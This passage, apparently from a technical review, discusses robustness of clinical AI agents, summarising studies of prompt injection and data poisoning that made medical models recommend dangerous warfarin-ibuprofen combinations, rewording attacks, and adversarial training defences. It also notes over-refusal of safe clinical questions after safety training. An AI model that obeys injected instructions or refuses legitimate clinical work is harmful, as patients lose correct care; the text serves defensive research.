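| Medical history | A mechanical heart valve appears in the note | No apixaban; refer for warfarin |
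| Side of the body | "weak left arm" becomes "weak right arm" | Same order, but a summary that names the right arm |

The last row belongs on the keep list for the order but on the change list for the summary, so a developer needs a separate pair of lists for each kind of output.

For this patient, the harmful outputs would include:

- more than 5 mg of apixaban per dose, or more than two doses a day;
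- apixaban together with warfarin or ibuprofen;
- an anticoagulant order that skips review although the note records bleeding;
- a half dose when she meets only one of the label's criteria, which would leave her with too little protection against a stroke;
- advice to double up after a missed dose or to ignore bleeding;
- a summary that omits or reverses the bleeding history.

Let f(x) be the order for note x, K(x) the altered notes that the keep list permits, and C(x) those on the change list. For an altered note x′, let A(x′) be the acceptable orders and H(x′) the harmful outputs. The specification then asks for stability on the keep list, an acceptable order on the change list, and validity on both:

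- f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in K(x).
- f(x′) is in A(x′) for every x′ in C(x).
- The agent's output for x′ is not in H(x′), for every x′ in K(x) or C(x).

A and H depend on the altered note, because the half dose is a mistake when the creatinine is 1.1 and correct when it is 1.6. Some edits fit on neither list, such as adding "bruises easily". Two doctors may disagree about whether to hold the order after that edit, so it is safer to require only that the output is not harmful.

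### Wrongful change

The most dangerous entry on the keep list is the injected instruction. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested it on hospital discharge notes from a public intensive-care database. They used GPT-4 to shorten 1,200 notes and set aside 200 for testing. For each note, a model had to say whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The attack added a one-sentence instruction to the request. In the drug task, the instruction was to include ibuprofen and warfarin for every patient, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

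Yang and colleagues also tried data poisoning. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 notes paired with the harmful answers, then gave them test notes with an ordinary request. The table shows how often two of the models recommended each item, as a percentage of notes.

| Model and condition | Vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no attack | 88.1 | 1.0 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o, injected sentence | 6.5 | 61.2 | 93.5 |
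| GPT-4o, poisoned fine-tuning | 20.4 | 60.2 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, no attack | 99.5 | 3.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, injected sentence | 2.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned fine-tuning | 12.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 |

Newer models were no safer than older ones. PMC-Llama 13B, a small medical model, best resisted the injected drug instruction, recommending the drug pair for only 11.4% of notes. Yang and colleagues attributed this to its poor grasp of instructions in general. After poisoned fine-tuning, it recommended the pair for 74.1% of notes.

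Poisoning barely lowered the models' exam scores. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, after fine-tuning on the poisoned drug answers, and 80.8% after fine-tuning on clean ones. A hospital that checked only exam scores would have missed the attack. Checking against the two lists would not catch it either, because the attack changes the model and leaves the note unaltered. Poisoning needs its own specification, stating how many training examples an attacker may alter.

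The results also apply less directly to a referral letter, because Yang and colleagues put the injected sentence in the instructions that a third-party application sends to the model, out of the user's sight. A model could in principle learn to treat a letter as information only, but it has no obvious basis for distrusting the application's instructions. The specification should therefore state where in the input an attacker can write.

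Yang and colleagues tried two defences. The first used GPT-4o to paraphrase the prompt before the model answered. This reduced the success of the injected sentence by an average of 33% for GPT-4o, but by only 6% for Llama-3.3. For poisoned models, the reductions were 43% and 17%, but they fell to 10% and zero when the attacker also used paraphrased prompts during the poisoning. The second defence shrank the models' fine-tuned weights, which were larger in poisoned models. This lowered the attack's success on X-ray orders from 100% to 72%, and had less effect on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

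Wrongful changes also happen without an attacker. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways. Some rewordings expanded abbreviations, while others replaced clinical terms with everyday ones or reordered the sentence. After several checks that the meaning had not changed, 1,761 remained. Sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters then answered these and the original questions.

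Rewording a question changed a model's answer 7% to 17% of the time on average, depending on the model and question set. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. This worst-case figure is the relevant one for a defence, because an attacker can try several wordings and keep the one that works. Reframing the question and using everyday language had the most effect, and changing abbreviations had little. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) likewise reports that models lose accuracy when patients tell their own stories.

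Medical fine-tuning did not consistently protect the models. But the models were small, and Alkaeed and colleagues had compressed them to save memory. Without compression, the worst-case rate for one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 12% on one question set, so the rates for a large current model could be much lower.

### Wrongful constancy

Prescribing rules usually have conditions, and a model may recall the rule without applying the condition. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 467 questions based on published drug-safety recommendations. Of these, 284 described a fixed case, and 183 came from comparisons in which changing one patient detail, such as age or kidney function, changed whether a safety rule applied. Across 28 models, mean accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases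 and 45.1% on the comparison questions. On average, the models answered both questions in a linked pair correctly only 20% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time.

The models were better at applying a warning than at dropping it. Mean accuracy was 57.7% when the changed detail switched a rule on and 37.1% when it switched the rule off. One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. For a patient at 52 mL/min, one model correctly reasoned that no drug on the list needed a lower dose, then chose tramadol anyway. Like this response, most of those that failed to drop a warning (85.6%) mentioned the changed detail.

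Such mistakes do harm, even though they can look like caution. An agent that remembers "elderly patient, poor kidneys, halve the apixaban" may still halve the dose after a corrected blood test shows normal kidney function. Mean accuracy was 51.5% on questions that depended on a kidney or dose threshold, compared with 84.5% on questions about pregnancy, where one plain fact points to a familiar warning. A developer should therefore test each entry on the change list in both directions.

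Free-text output can also make it hard to see that a model has failed to respond to a change in its input. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, altered the conclusions of radiology reports and checked whether summaries written for patients reflected the changes. In one example, "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall became "severe", and "no evidence of" inflammation became "cannot exclude". The researchers compiled a dictionary of 247 terms with replacements that change the meaning, had a radiologist validate it, and used it to alter 13,801 CT and MRI reports.

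The main test used a sample of 300 reports. Six models summarised each report under two prompts, with three levels of word replacement and two of deletion, which made 18,000 pairs of original and altered summaries. GPT-5 acted as judge. The best model, GPT-5-mini, fully reflected the replaced words in about 39% of its summaries and partly in another 43%. It handled deletions of whole findings much better, at 87% to 90%. The table shows which replacements its summaries missed.

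| Replaced term | Missed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% |
| Certainty | 22.3% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% |
| Disease | 8.1% |

The harshest level replaced up to 16 terms in one report, so a short summary was bound to lose some. The miss rates also depend on matching the dictionary's terms, including plurals and similar forms, against the judge's list of differences, so a summary that correctly wrote "kidney" for "renal" could count as a miss. Two radiologists rated 105 of the cases to check the judge, GPT-5. Their agreement, measured by macro F1 score (where 1 is perfect), was 0.53 with each other and 0.55 and 0.56 with GPT-5. GPT-5 was about as good a judge as a second radiologist, but neither gives a precise measurement.

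The experiment also found some wrongful changes. When words in the report were replaced, about 15% of GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to preserve the unaltered facts, and nearly 30% added something found in neither version of the report. Of 100 such additions sorted by hand, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report did not support.

### One failure rate for both

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, report a much higher failure rate than the other studies. They took 100 MedQA questions that each of 16 models had answered correctly and let an automated attacker alter them for up to five rounds, stopping at the first wrong answer. The median model failed on 94% of its questions, and the most robust, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

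Three of the attacker's six tools leave the correct answer unchanged: an irrelevant story, a misleading hint (such as a colleague's preference for the wrong drug) and extra wrong options. The other three change it. One replaces the right option with "none of the options are correct", another inverts the question by asking which treatment is not the best, and the last inserts an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C, which the model should report. The 94% therefore combines cases where the model wrongly changed its answer with cases where it wrongly kept it. This makes the figure little help in choosing a defence, although Pan and colleagues also give results for each tool. Inverted questions had the highest average failure rate, at 60%.

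Some of the altered questions were also faulty. Two physicians judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, 97% of those with impossible values, and 86% of those with extra options. An attack that continues until the model fails tends to find the faulty ones, because a sensible answer to a question with a wrong answer key counts as a failure. This raises the 94% figure but can't explain a rate that high.

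The same tools also worked outside exams, on 192 open-ended health conversations marked against physicians' criteria. In an average of 76% of cases, a single altered prompt made the six best models break a criterion they had previously met.

### Clinical plausibility

Much of this testing uses inputs that no doctor or patient would write. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature up to September 2025 and found 33 studies that tested how robust medical language models are. Two physicians judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly ask each study's questions in routine work. They answered yes for 11 studies, no for 19 and partly for three. Experts took part in 19 of the 33 studies, but the physicians answered yes for only eight of those.

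Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 relied on what Chang and colleagues call intentional misrepresentation, such as hidden instructions or a demand to defend a known wrong answer. Three did not match any real workflow, for example because they replaced medical terms with a mask symbol, and one swapped a basic attribute of the patient. A prompt with false or missing information can still be plausible if the person writing it wants help and is not trying to deceive, as when a patient misremembers a dose or a handover note has a gap.

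The review puts what appear to be earlier versions of the work by Yang and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues among the implausible studies. That verdict needs qualifying for a security specification, because routine use is the right standard for accidents but not for attacks, such as a line hidden in a referral letter. For attacks, the developer should ask whether someone could get the text in front of the agent. Chang and colleagues themselves regard the two kinds of test as complementary. Each entry on the keep list could be labelled "accident" or "attack" so that nobody mistakes a failure rate under attack for the rate in routine use.

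| Study | Failure tested | Could the altered input occur in a clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Wrongful change | Only through an attacker |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Wrongful change | Yes, though the questions come from exams |
| Hou and colleagues | Wrongful constancy | Yes; the cases are invented but the details are ordinary |
| Paschali and colleagues | Mainly wrongful constancy | Yes for severity, location and certainty; swapped diseases mostly as dictation errors |
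| Pan and colleagues | Both | Yes for stray details and mistyped values; no for inverted exam questions |

### Why edit counts and embeddings mislead

A count of changed tokens can't replace the two lists with a single, simpler distance, because deleting "no" is a smaller edit than most harmless rewordings.

The usual alternative is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists, and a value of 1 means they point the same way. Embeddings handle synonyms well but are unreliable for reversals of meaning. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports a similarity of up to 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour". *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a working safety check that raised an alarm when the similarity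 between an instruction and its rewritten version fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

Frias's explanation is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing nearly all of them. In the test texts, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full paraphrases about 6%. A score that mostly reflects wording will therefore rank the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of overlap, the two best embedding models distinguished them fairly well, so their embeddings capture some of the difference in meaning. The study was not clinical and had only ten pairs of texts per condition. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) similarly notes that, in radiology,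 the training goals of general embeddings do not specify how much a wrong side, severity or measurement should matter.

Output scoring has the same problem. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in 15 languages that includes misspellings, distracting text, and risk factors that the question mentions and then rules out. For the ruled-out risk factors, the average semantic similarity between answers with and without the extra text ranged from 0.53 to 0.78. These scores don't show whether any patient would have received a different drug.

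A model trained to compare medical statements comes closer to meeting the requirements of the two lists. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) measures how well one such model, Jev, separates altered sentences from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Jev scored 0.977 for false negations, 0.984 for changed locations and 0.975 for changed severity, but only 0.562 for added typing errors. The low score for typing errors is appropriate because, under the keep list, they should be ignored. But at its standard threshold Jev still missed about 8% of false negations, which is too many for it to define the perturbation set alone.

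### What clinicians' checks add and cost

Clinicians are needed most for the change list. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of how models handle altered cases, asked six models to make a small, realistic edit to a case so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) produced a valid edit. In more than half of the failures, the edit was plausible but did not make the specified answer correct. A developer who trained on such edits without checking them would often teach the agent to change an order that should have stayed the same.

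For the keep list, automated filters can do most of the screening. Alkaeed and colleagues accepted a rewording only if at least two of three language models judged that it and the original implied each other, which cut 2,000 rewordings to 1,776. Two further models and a clinician then reviewed those, and the clinician rejected only 15. The clinician's review still took three weeks for 200 exam questions. A study with a single reviewer also can't measure disagreement between reviewers, which can be considerable. In Hou and colleagues' study, the experts checking the questions initially agreed on their validity in 85.3% of cases.

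Having clinicians approve rules, as Paschali and colleagues did with their 247 terms, takes less time than having them approve finished texts. Rules also suit a certificate, which has to cover every permitted combination of edits. If 20 words in the referral note each have three approved substitutes, there are 4²⁰ versions of the note, or about a trillion. Substitutes that are harmless one at a time may be misleading together, and nobody can read every version, but clinicians can check a random sample. If they find no fault in 300 versions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all versions are faulty. An attacker will look for the faulty ones, though, so words that affect the dose should have few substitutes or none.

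### What the law asks

European law requires protection against altered inputs but leaves the specification to the developer. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs, with measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial examples. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It lists data poisoning and model evasion, another term for adversarial examples, among the threats manufacturers should consider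 when applying to market a device. FDA guidance is not binding, but a separate statute requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for handling security vulnerabilities. Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a perturbation set, a certified radius or an acceptable failure rate.

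## Adversarial training of a model that writes clinical text

Researchers first applied adversarial training to medical language models that could classify text but not write it. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested four such models, all descendants of BERT, on five tasks. These included naming the relation between a disease and a treatment, and deciding whether one clinical sentence follows from another. Attacks that misspelt words lowered the scores by an average of 21 percentage points, and attacks that replaced words lowered them by 18.9.

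Moradi and Samwald then altered training examples in the same ways, mixed them with the originals and retrained the models. Scores under attack rose by 11.3 points on average, recovering more than half of the loss. Scores on clean text also rose, by 2.4 points, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images. The altered examples probably helped by adding training data. When training included both kinds of alteration, the gain on clean text was largest (3.9 points) for the task with 675 training examples and smallest (2.3 points) for the one with 190,000.

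Some of the alterations changed the meaning, though. One attack turned "acute STEMI" into "severe STEMI" and kept the old label. A STEMI is a type of heart attack. "Acute" means it came on suddenly and "severe" describes how bad it is, so training on examples like this teaches a model to ignore a clinical difference. The attacks chose replacement words with similar embeddings, which are a poor guide to clinical meaning. Moradi and Samwald also do not say whether they generated new attacks against the retrained models or reused the examples that had fooled the old ones.

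Finding the worst altered input takes much longer for an agent that writes notes and orders than for a classifier, because the methods that work on today's large models need far more computation per attack. The developer also has to decide what the agent should write in response to that input, since there is no label to copy.

### The cost of searching in text

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but in text has to replace whole tokens. For a 100-token referral note and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 5 million ways to replace one token and about 12 trillion ways to replace two. The attacker can use the gradient to guess which replacements might work, but has to run the model to check them.

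A single attack text can take hundreds of thousands of runs, according to Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. R2D2, the first adversarial training method to work well on large language models, saved time by updating its attack texts only every few training steps. It still needed more than 100 hours of GPU time for a model with 7 billion parameters, as *MixAT* (2025) reports. (A GPU is the type of chip that runs these models.)

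Later searches are faster but still need a lot of compute. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SecPO* that the fastest gradient-based searches take about one GPU-minute per example, or 319 GPU-hours for their 19,157 training examples. They instead had a second language model write and refine the attack texts, with up to 240 attempts per example. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

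### Perturbing embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids the search through text. The first layer of a language model turns each token into an embedding, here a list of up to several thousand numbers. These numbers can change by any amount, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels. In the attack used by Xhonneux and colleagues, each of 10 steps adjusts the embeddings, and the total change to each token's embedding is at most ε, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding.

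Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, a safe reply s and a harmful reply h. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

δ* = argmax over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ln P(h | e(x) + δ)

Here e(x) stands for the embeddings of the request and δᵢ for the change to the i-th one. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise:

E [ −ln P(s | e(x) + δ*) + ln P(h | e(x) + δ*) ] − E [ ln P(y | u) ]

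The first average is over the safety examples. Its first term makes the safe reply more likely under the worst perturbation, and its second makes the harmful reply less likely. The last part, the utility term, is an average over ordinary requests u with good answers y. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing every request.

The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of the harmful reply from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss by 6.9, as much as raising the probability of the safe reply from 0.1% to 100%. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for both terms, beyond which further improvement barely lowers the loss. Their whole training run needed 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

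The method does not guarantee protection against attacks made of real words. The embeddings of two unrelated tokens are typically much further apart than a tenth of their size, so the ball around one token will rarely contain another. Most text attacks therefore lie outside the perturbation set, and protection against them depends on the training generalising beyond that set. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and in the best cases every text attack in the main tests failed.

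In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation based on a simplified language model that reads pairs of numbers in its prompt and predicts the next value, while an attacker alters some of the pairs. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under such attacks, and the limit falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. This guarantee is weaker when the embedding matrix has very large or very small singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions.

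Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of these values. On six real models and six attacks, CAT with the penalty balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT alone. The proof covers a far simpler model than any that writes clinical notes, so it makes the extrapolation plausible but does not show how far it holds.

The extrapolation failed in at least one case, when Chen and colleagues used embedding perturbations to train an 8-billion-parameter model to resist instructions hidden in documents. Across six settings, between 2.2% and 7.0% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.8% after training on simple, fixed attack texts. In one setting, the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 46.5% to 25.9%.

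### Hidden layers, paraphrases and hard examples

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden activations, the intermediate results computed between the embeddings and the output. Xhonneux and colleagues note that an early version sometimes made a model more likely to lose its learned response to triggers planted by data poisoning. That would be useful to a hospital that fine-tunes on data it cannot fully check.

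*MixAT* combines attacks on text and embeddings. A language model first paraphrases the harmful request to make it more persuasive, and the attack then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. The ball of perturbations is therefore centred on a point that is already dangerous, and the paraphrases take little compute to produce. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, in per cent. The last column covers safe questions that sound dangerous.

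| Training method | At least one attack works | Harmless requests answered | Dangerous-sounding safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 77.5 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 70.0 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| Latent training, KL version | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| Latent training, SFT version | 52.5 | 45.0 | 38.4 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 97.5 | 74.0 |
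| MixAT with searched attack texts | 7.5 | 92.5 | 56.4 |

MixAT is the best compromise here. The two rows for latent training are reproductions and may understate its performance. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests against the published latent-trained model, compared with 82.5% against CAT.

The last column matters most for medicine, because doctors routinely ask questions that sound dangerous, such as how much paracetamol is fatal. After training with MixAT, Llama 3 8B answered 40.0% of such questions, down from 98.0%.

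Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how training combines the losses of different examples. Ordinary training takes their average. The new method, WARDEN, lets an imaginary opponent shift weight towards the examples with the highest losses. It limits the shift by its KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Apart from a term that helps to set τ, the average loss then becomes:

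τ · ln( average of exp(L/τ) )

A small τ concentrates training on the hardest examples. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3, the last gets 86% of the weight with τ = 1 and 31% with τ = 10, compared with 25% in a plain average.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left the model vulnerable to many attacks. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO, a version of CAT without the utility term, and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT itself. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the rate for CAT to zero, but the model then handled only 65% of harmless requests properly.

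Giving hard examples extra weight would suit a clinical agent whose dangerous errors are rare. It would also increase the effect of mistakes in the training data, because an altered note paired with the wrong target order tends to have a high loss.

### Why a refusal is an easy target

In Xhonneux and colleagues' data, the safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The other methods built on CAT also mostly train the model to refuse. This keeps the task close to classification, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request, and one short sentence serves as the label. A refusal also stays correct however far the attack moves the embeddings of a harmful request.

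Adversarial training can teach a clinical model to ignore changes that should alter its orders. Suppose the attack perturbs the embeddings of "creatinine 1.1 mg/dL" in an 82-year-old patient's referral note until the model treats the value as 1.6. The right dose of apixaban would then be 2.5 mg, but the training target is still 5 mg. The model would learn to ignore kidney function, which is wrongful constancy. Nobody can spot the error by reading the note, because perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the embeddings of numbers, units and negations fixed during the attack.

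Refusal is also a poor training target for most clinical requests. If the agent learns to refuse whenever a note looks unusual, an attacker can deny a patient treatment by making the patient's note look unusual.

### Three targets for a clinical answer

The most direct target is a reference text. For an altered note x′ with reference answer y*, the loss is −ln P(y* | x′), usually averaged over the tokens. This loss can penalise a harmless paraphrase more than a wrong dose, as in the earlier example of the 60-token answer. It also requires a correct answer for every training note, and someone has to write a new answer for each note altered by an entry on the change list.

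Agreement with the clean answer needs no reference text. The developer runs the model on the original note x and on the altered note x′, and penalises the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ P(y | x) · ln( P(y | x) / P(y | x′) )

If the model gives 5 mg a probability of 90% and 2.5 mg a probability of 10% on the original note, and the attack swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. The divergence is the same if the attack swaps probabilities of 90% and 10% for "twice daily" and "BD", although these mean the same thing and the prescription has not changed.

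A more serious fault is that the clean answer may be wrong. If the model halves the dose because of age alone on both the clean and altered notes, the divergence is zero and training does not correct the mistake. The model can also reach zero divergence by giving the same answer to every note. The developer can prevent this by taking the clean answer from a frozen copy of the original model, so that training changes only the answer to the altered note.

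Chen and colleagues showed how much the choice of frozen answer matters. Earlier training against injected instructions compared the new model's behaviour with the original model's behaviour on the attacked input, where the original usually followed the injected instruction. Chen and colleagues compared it with the original's behaviour on the clean input instead. With the same method of generating attacks in training, this change lowered the success rates of three adaptive attacks from 23.5–31.9% to 7.0–12.3%, and the model's average score on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The clean answer is the right target for injected instructions because they should have no effect, but using it for an edit on the change list would teach the agent to ignore the edit.

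The third target is a reward from a judge. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same altered note, the judge scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If four drafts score 2, 8, 8 and 6, the average is 6, so the second and third become more likely and the first less likely. A judge can accept any safe wording, so this is the most natural target for advice and summaries.

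A model trained on a judge's scores will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, such as long or confident answers. The false line in the note that misled the model may also mislead the judge. Because the developer inserted that line, they can show the judge the original note instead. Training also fails on the most successful attacks. If all four drafts contain the wrong dose and score 1, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

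The agent that drafts the anticoagulant order could use different targets for different parts of its output.

| Alteration to the note | Target for drug, dose and frequency | Target for the surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| On the keep list | The order for the original note, after a pharmacist has checked it | The frozen model's answer to the original note |
| On the change list | A new order that a clinician has approved | A judge that checks whether the text reflects the changed fact |
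| None | The checked order | The frozen model's answer |

The last row serves as the utility term. The second row resembles the balanced training of Chen, Ji and Evans, which used antonyms as well as synonyms. Medical systems have so far used simpler setups.

### SafeMed-R1

Pramana and colleagues trained SafeMed-R1, which answers written questions about medical images, first on reference answers and then with a reward from a judge. They took 88,995 image-question pairs from a multiple-choice benchmark that draws on 73 public datasets, and kept 17,662 for testing. The images came from eight modalities, including CT, ultrasound and microscopy. They started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, and made two versions. One answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. Only the reasoning version was trained with the judge's reward.

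| Model | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under PGD attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B without medical training | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| Ordinary training, direct answer | 95.43 | 26.07 |
| Ordinary training, with reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 |
| Adversarial training, direct answer | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| Adversarial training, with reasoning | 91.47 | 84.45 |

Pramana and colleagues report a gain of 59 percentage points under attack, but much of it repairs damage from the ordinary medical training. The gain over the untuned model is 25 points, which is still large. This comparison is approximate. The untuned model's scores for the separate modalities are all whole percentages, which suggests that they tested it on a smaller sample.

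Adversarial training took 192 hours per modality on a cluster of 16 GPUs, a moderate increase over the 144 hours for ordinary training.

The evidence that written reasoning makes a model more robust is weak. The reasoning version scored 2.2 points higher after adversarial training but slightly lower after ordinary training. The two versions also started from different variants of the base model.

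The reward depends on the quality of the reasoning, not on whether the final answer is right. According to the appendix, the judge is ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a general reward model built on a text-only language model. It cannot compare the reasoning with the scan, so it could give a high score to a fluent explanation of a finding that is not there. Pramana and colleagues suspect a "mild misalignment" between good reasoning scores and correct answers.

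The paper is also inconsistent about what the training attack altered. The main text says it was mainly the image, but the appendix says it was the input embeddings. If the main text is right, the model faced the same type of attack in training and testing. If the appendix is right, robustness carried over from embeddings to pixels, which would be a more interesting result.

The tests covered only PGD attacks on images. The paper describes how to add randomised smoothing to the finished model, but reports no certified radii and says the procedure requires too much computation for realistic medical workloads.

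### A medical agent with several defences

*Research on Security Enhancement Methods for Adversarial Robust Large Language Model Intelligent* (Hu, 2026) describes a system closer to a clinical agent. ARSM-Agent handles triage, treatment suggestions and questions about drug risks. It scores each input for signs of attack, retrieves medical evidence, checks the output against a knowledge graph and declines to answer when its confidence is low. The system also uses adversarial training, with a loss that weights accuracy at 0.3, the KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions at 0.3, safe refusal at 0.2 and consistency with medical knowledge at 0.2.

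| System | Accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 76.6 | 42.1 |
| Retrieval of evidence | 85.1 | 27.5 |
| Input filter | 83.8 | 25.3 |
| Adversarial training | 86.0 | 18.9 |
| ARSM-Agent | 92.3 | 8.7 |

On these figures, adversarial training is the strongest single defence, but the complete system does better. False evidence was the most successful attack on ARSM-Agent, at 11.3%, and rewording was the least successful, at 6.2%. Hu removed four of the system's modules one at a time, but not adversarial training, so its contribution to the complete system's 8.7% is unknown.

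Hu does not name the base model, so it is hard to know what these results apply to. The accuracy loss is written for a fixed set of classes, and the system takes 186 milliseconds per decision, which both suggest that the output is more likely to be short labels than written notes. The training, validation and test samples add up to 9,500, but Hu gives the total as 10,000. Most importantly, Hu tested ARSM-Agent only against a fixed set of four attack types, not against an attacker who knew about its filter and confidence threshold.

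### From one type of scan to others

A hospital cannot collect attacks for every specialty, so robustness learned in one should ideally carry over to the rest. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical vision-language models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. They added misleading cues to bone-fracture X-rays, trained the models for one pass on 17,200 such examples, and tested them on other datasets, which included MRI and ultrasound. The table gives percentage accuracy on questions about whole images. Guessing would score 41.7%.

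| Misleading cue | 7B, before | 7B, after | 72B, before | 72B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 66.6 |
| False caption inside the image | 2.3 | 13.7 | 3.5 | 16.2 |
| False caption in the prompt | 15.0 | 43.8 | 8.2 | 51.0 |
| Suggested answer in the prompt | 41.6 | 50.2 | 75.0 | 63.5 |

Robustness transferred, most clearly for false captions in the prompt, which of these cues are the most like a false line in a referral note. Accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. But both models still did far worse than guessing when the false caption was inside the image, so Guasch-Martí and colleagues go too far in calling the transfer reliable.

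The extra training also made the 72B model less accurate when the prompt suggested an answer. But before that training, the model had done better with a suggestion than without one, perhaps because it had learned to rule out whatever the prompt suggested. After the training, the suggestion made little difference, which is arguably what a developer wants.

The experiment changed the type of scan but used the same kinds of misleading cue in training and testing, so it does not show whether the models would resist a new kind of attack.

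### What a fair test includes

Chen and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have broken many published defences, including one that let through 2.9% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 90% of adaptive ones. A fair test must therefore include attacks designed against the finished model with full knowledge of its defences, and its results must include the number of attempts each attack had. An attacker writing to a hospital may get only one attempt, but could first practise on an open copy of the same model.

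The test also needs several kinds of attack, and a case should count as a failure if any of them succeeds. Results for the published CAT version of Zephyr-7B show how much the counting method matters. Zhang and colleagues tested it with four attacks, which had an average success rate of 5%. *MixAT* tested the same model with seven attacks, and at least one worked on 70% of requests.

Both papers used only 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the success rate. Even if all 40 attacks fail, the true success rate could be as high as 7%. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses attacks on both text and embeddings. The text attacks represent the realistic threat, and the embedding attacks approximate the worst case. The sender of a referral letter can't alter embeddings directly, but embedding attacks are a harder test of a defence.

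Usefulness needs testing under the same conditions as safety. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations used the usual chat formatting to test safety but not usefulness. When both tests used it, R2D2 often refused harmless requests. The results for SafeMed-R1 show that a clinical test should also include the model before any medical training. The test also needs edits from the change list, because without them an agent that orders 5 mg of apixaban for everyone would look perfectly robust.

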